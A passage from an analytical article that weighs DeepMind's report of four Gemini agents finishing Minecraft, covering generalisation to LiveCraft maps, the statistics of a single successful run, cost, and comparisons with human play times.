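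Argon's prior knowledge is harder to discount. Players have documented every step to killing the dragon, and programmers have published a lot of Mineflayer code, so an agent that finishes Minecraft may do badly in a game that nobody has written about. Faldor and colleagues accept this, but reply that the run tests whether a general-purpose coding agent can turn what it knows into working programs and teamwork over a day, not whether it can play an unfamiliar game.

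That is a fair description of the programming. The models in LiveCraft have surely also read a lot about Minecraft, but none of them got to the end with Basic tools. A model that knows the recipe for an Eye of Ender still has to get the blaze powder back past Ghasts.

The evidence on teamwork is weaker. The agents shared work and rescued one another's items, but DeepMind reports no run with a single Gemini agent, so we don't know how much using four agents helped. A single agent would have had to do all the work itself, but it wouldn't have needed to coordinate with others.

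LiveCraft's 70 player-made maps offer a rough test of how well success on the familiar route carries over to other tasks. They include mazes, puzzles, obstacle courses and other challenges, often with their own rules. With Macro tools in real time, Claude averaged 98.9 on the eight stages but only 39.6 on the 20 maps in the default set. For the other three systems, switching from Basic to Macro tools added less than 4 points on the maps. On a map where players must survive waves of monsters, GLM-5.3-flash went looking for food and died, apparently without understanding the rules.

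The maps are less familiar to the models, and the Macro tools were built for survival play. Either could explain the drop. In both cases, a system's high score on the route to the dragon was a poor predictor of how well it would do elsewhere in the game.

Faldor and colleagues write that complex software engineering and business tasks demand the same long-horizon coding and coordination. Some of the skills overlap, such as debugging, keeping notes and recovering from a failed step. But mistakes do unusually little harm in Minecraft. The team died 605 times, and a death usually meant losing only a few items and walking for some minutes. A company could not let agents fail that often while learning on its customers' accounts.

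### One success in one trial

DeepMind describes "a single run, the first launch we tried". Faldor and colleagues themselves say that one run can't show how often the setup would succeed, and a short calculation shows that it rules out few possible success rates.

Suppose the setup succeeds with probability p each time, independently. The chance of n successes in n runs is then pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

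pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

For one run, the bound is 5%. A setup that fails 19 times out of 20 would still produce a result like DeepMind's once in every 20 first attempts. The true rate may be much higher, but one run alone can't rule out 5%. Three successes in three runs would raise the bound to 37%, and ten in ten to 74%. To show a success rate of at least 95% in this way, DeepMind would need 59 successes in a row.

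The bound depends on this being the first launch. If the researchers had tried 20 times and reported the one success, it would be about 0.26%. Publication can still favor success, since a laboratory has less reason to write a paper when its agents fail.

There is also reason to think the real rate is well above 5%. In a world that is never reset, a team can recover from almost any setback, so it might succeed quite often given enough time. But the success rate then depends on the deadline. DeepMind set none, and this run would have failed under a 24-hour limit.

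The six server restarts add a little uncertainty, because together they could have undone up to half an hour of play. A restart could erase an item the agents had just collected or restore one they had just lost, so a well-timed rollback could have saved the team some work, but half an hour is too little to explain a 27-hour success. The Observer, DeepMind's fifth agent, was allowed to step in if the environment broke, for instance if a tool stopped working, but not to help with strategy.

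Ten more runs would cost about $10,400 in tokens at the standard price, so money is unlikely to stop Google from measuring the success rate. The 59 runs would cost about $61,000.

### How long people take

Faldor and colleagues give two human times for comparison. On HowLongToBeat, a website where players report how long games took them, the median for Minecraft's main story is 45 hours. The speedrunning record for a random seed is under seven minutes.

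The team's 27 hours look fast beside the median, but four players took part. Together they spent

4 × 27.2 ≈ 109 player-hours,

about 2.4 times the median. That comparison may be too harsh, because four people wouldn't finish in a quarter of the time either. They would have to wait for one another, and only some of the work can go on in parallel. The agents also had programs running for only about 40% of the time, or 44 player-hours, but a person's 45 hours include thinking too.

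The median of 45 hours is far more than a determined player needs, because many people who eventually kill the dragon spend most of their time building, exploring and farming. That makes it a flawed comparison for the Gemini agents, whose only goal was to kill the dragon.

The team took almost 250 times as long as the speedrunning record, but DeepMind was reporting its first run. Speedrunners practise for years and abandon attempts that start badly, so a record is the best of a great many runs.

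Joseph Suarez, a reinforcement-learning researcher, objected that children do this in an afternoon. A child who already knows Minecraft well may be able to, since experts need only minutes. A complete beginner is less likely to, since people who had never played Minecraft succeeded at only about 19% of short tasks on their first attempt in DeepMind's tests of SIMA 2. Suarez's comparison is also about speed, and DeepMind never claimed that its agents were fast.

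His objection is stronger against the idea that the agents play as people do. A child plays Minecraft with just a picture, a keyboard and a mouse, and soon learns to find the way home. The systems in LiveCraft had far more written knowledge of the game than any child, but could not complete a single stage that way. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from the screen "remains much harder".

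KradleBench, a benchmark released in November 2026, compares AI models with a human player. It comes from Kradle, whose platform runs AI agents in Minecraft 1.20.4, the version the Gemini team played. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads overall, but the human player leads in combat. LiveCraft points to the same weakness. On its six default maps that need quick reactions, such as fights and jumping courses, the systems averaged no more than 5 points out of 100 in real time, whichever interface they used.
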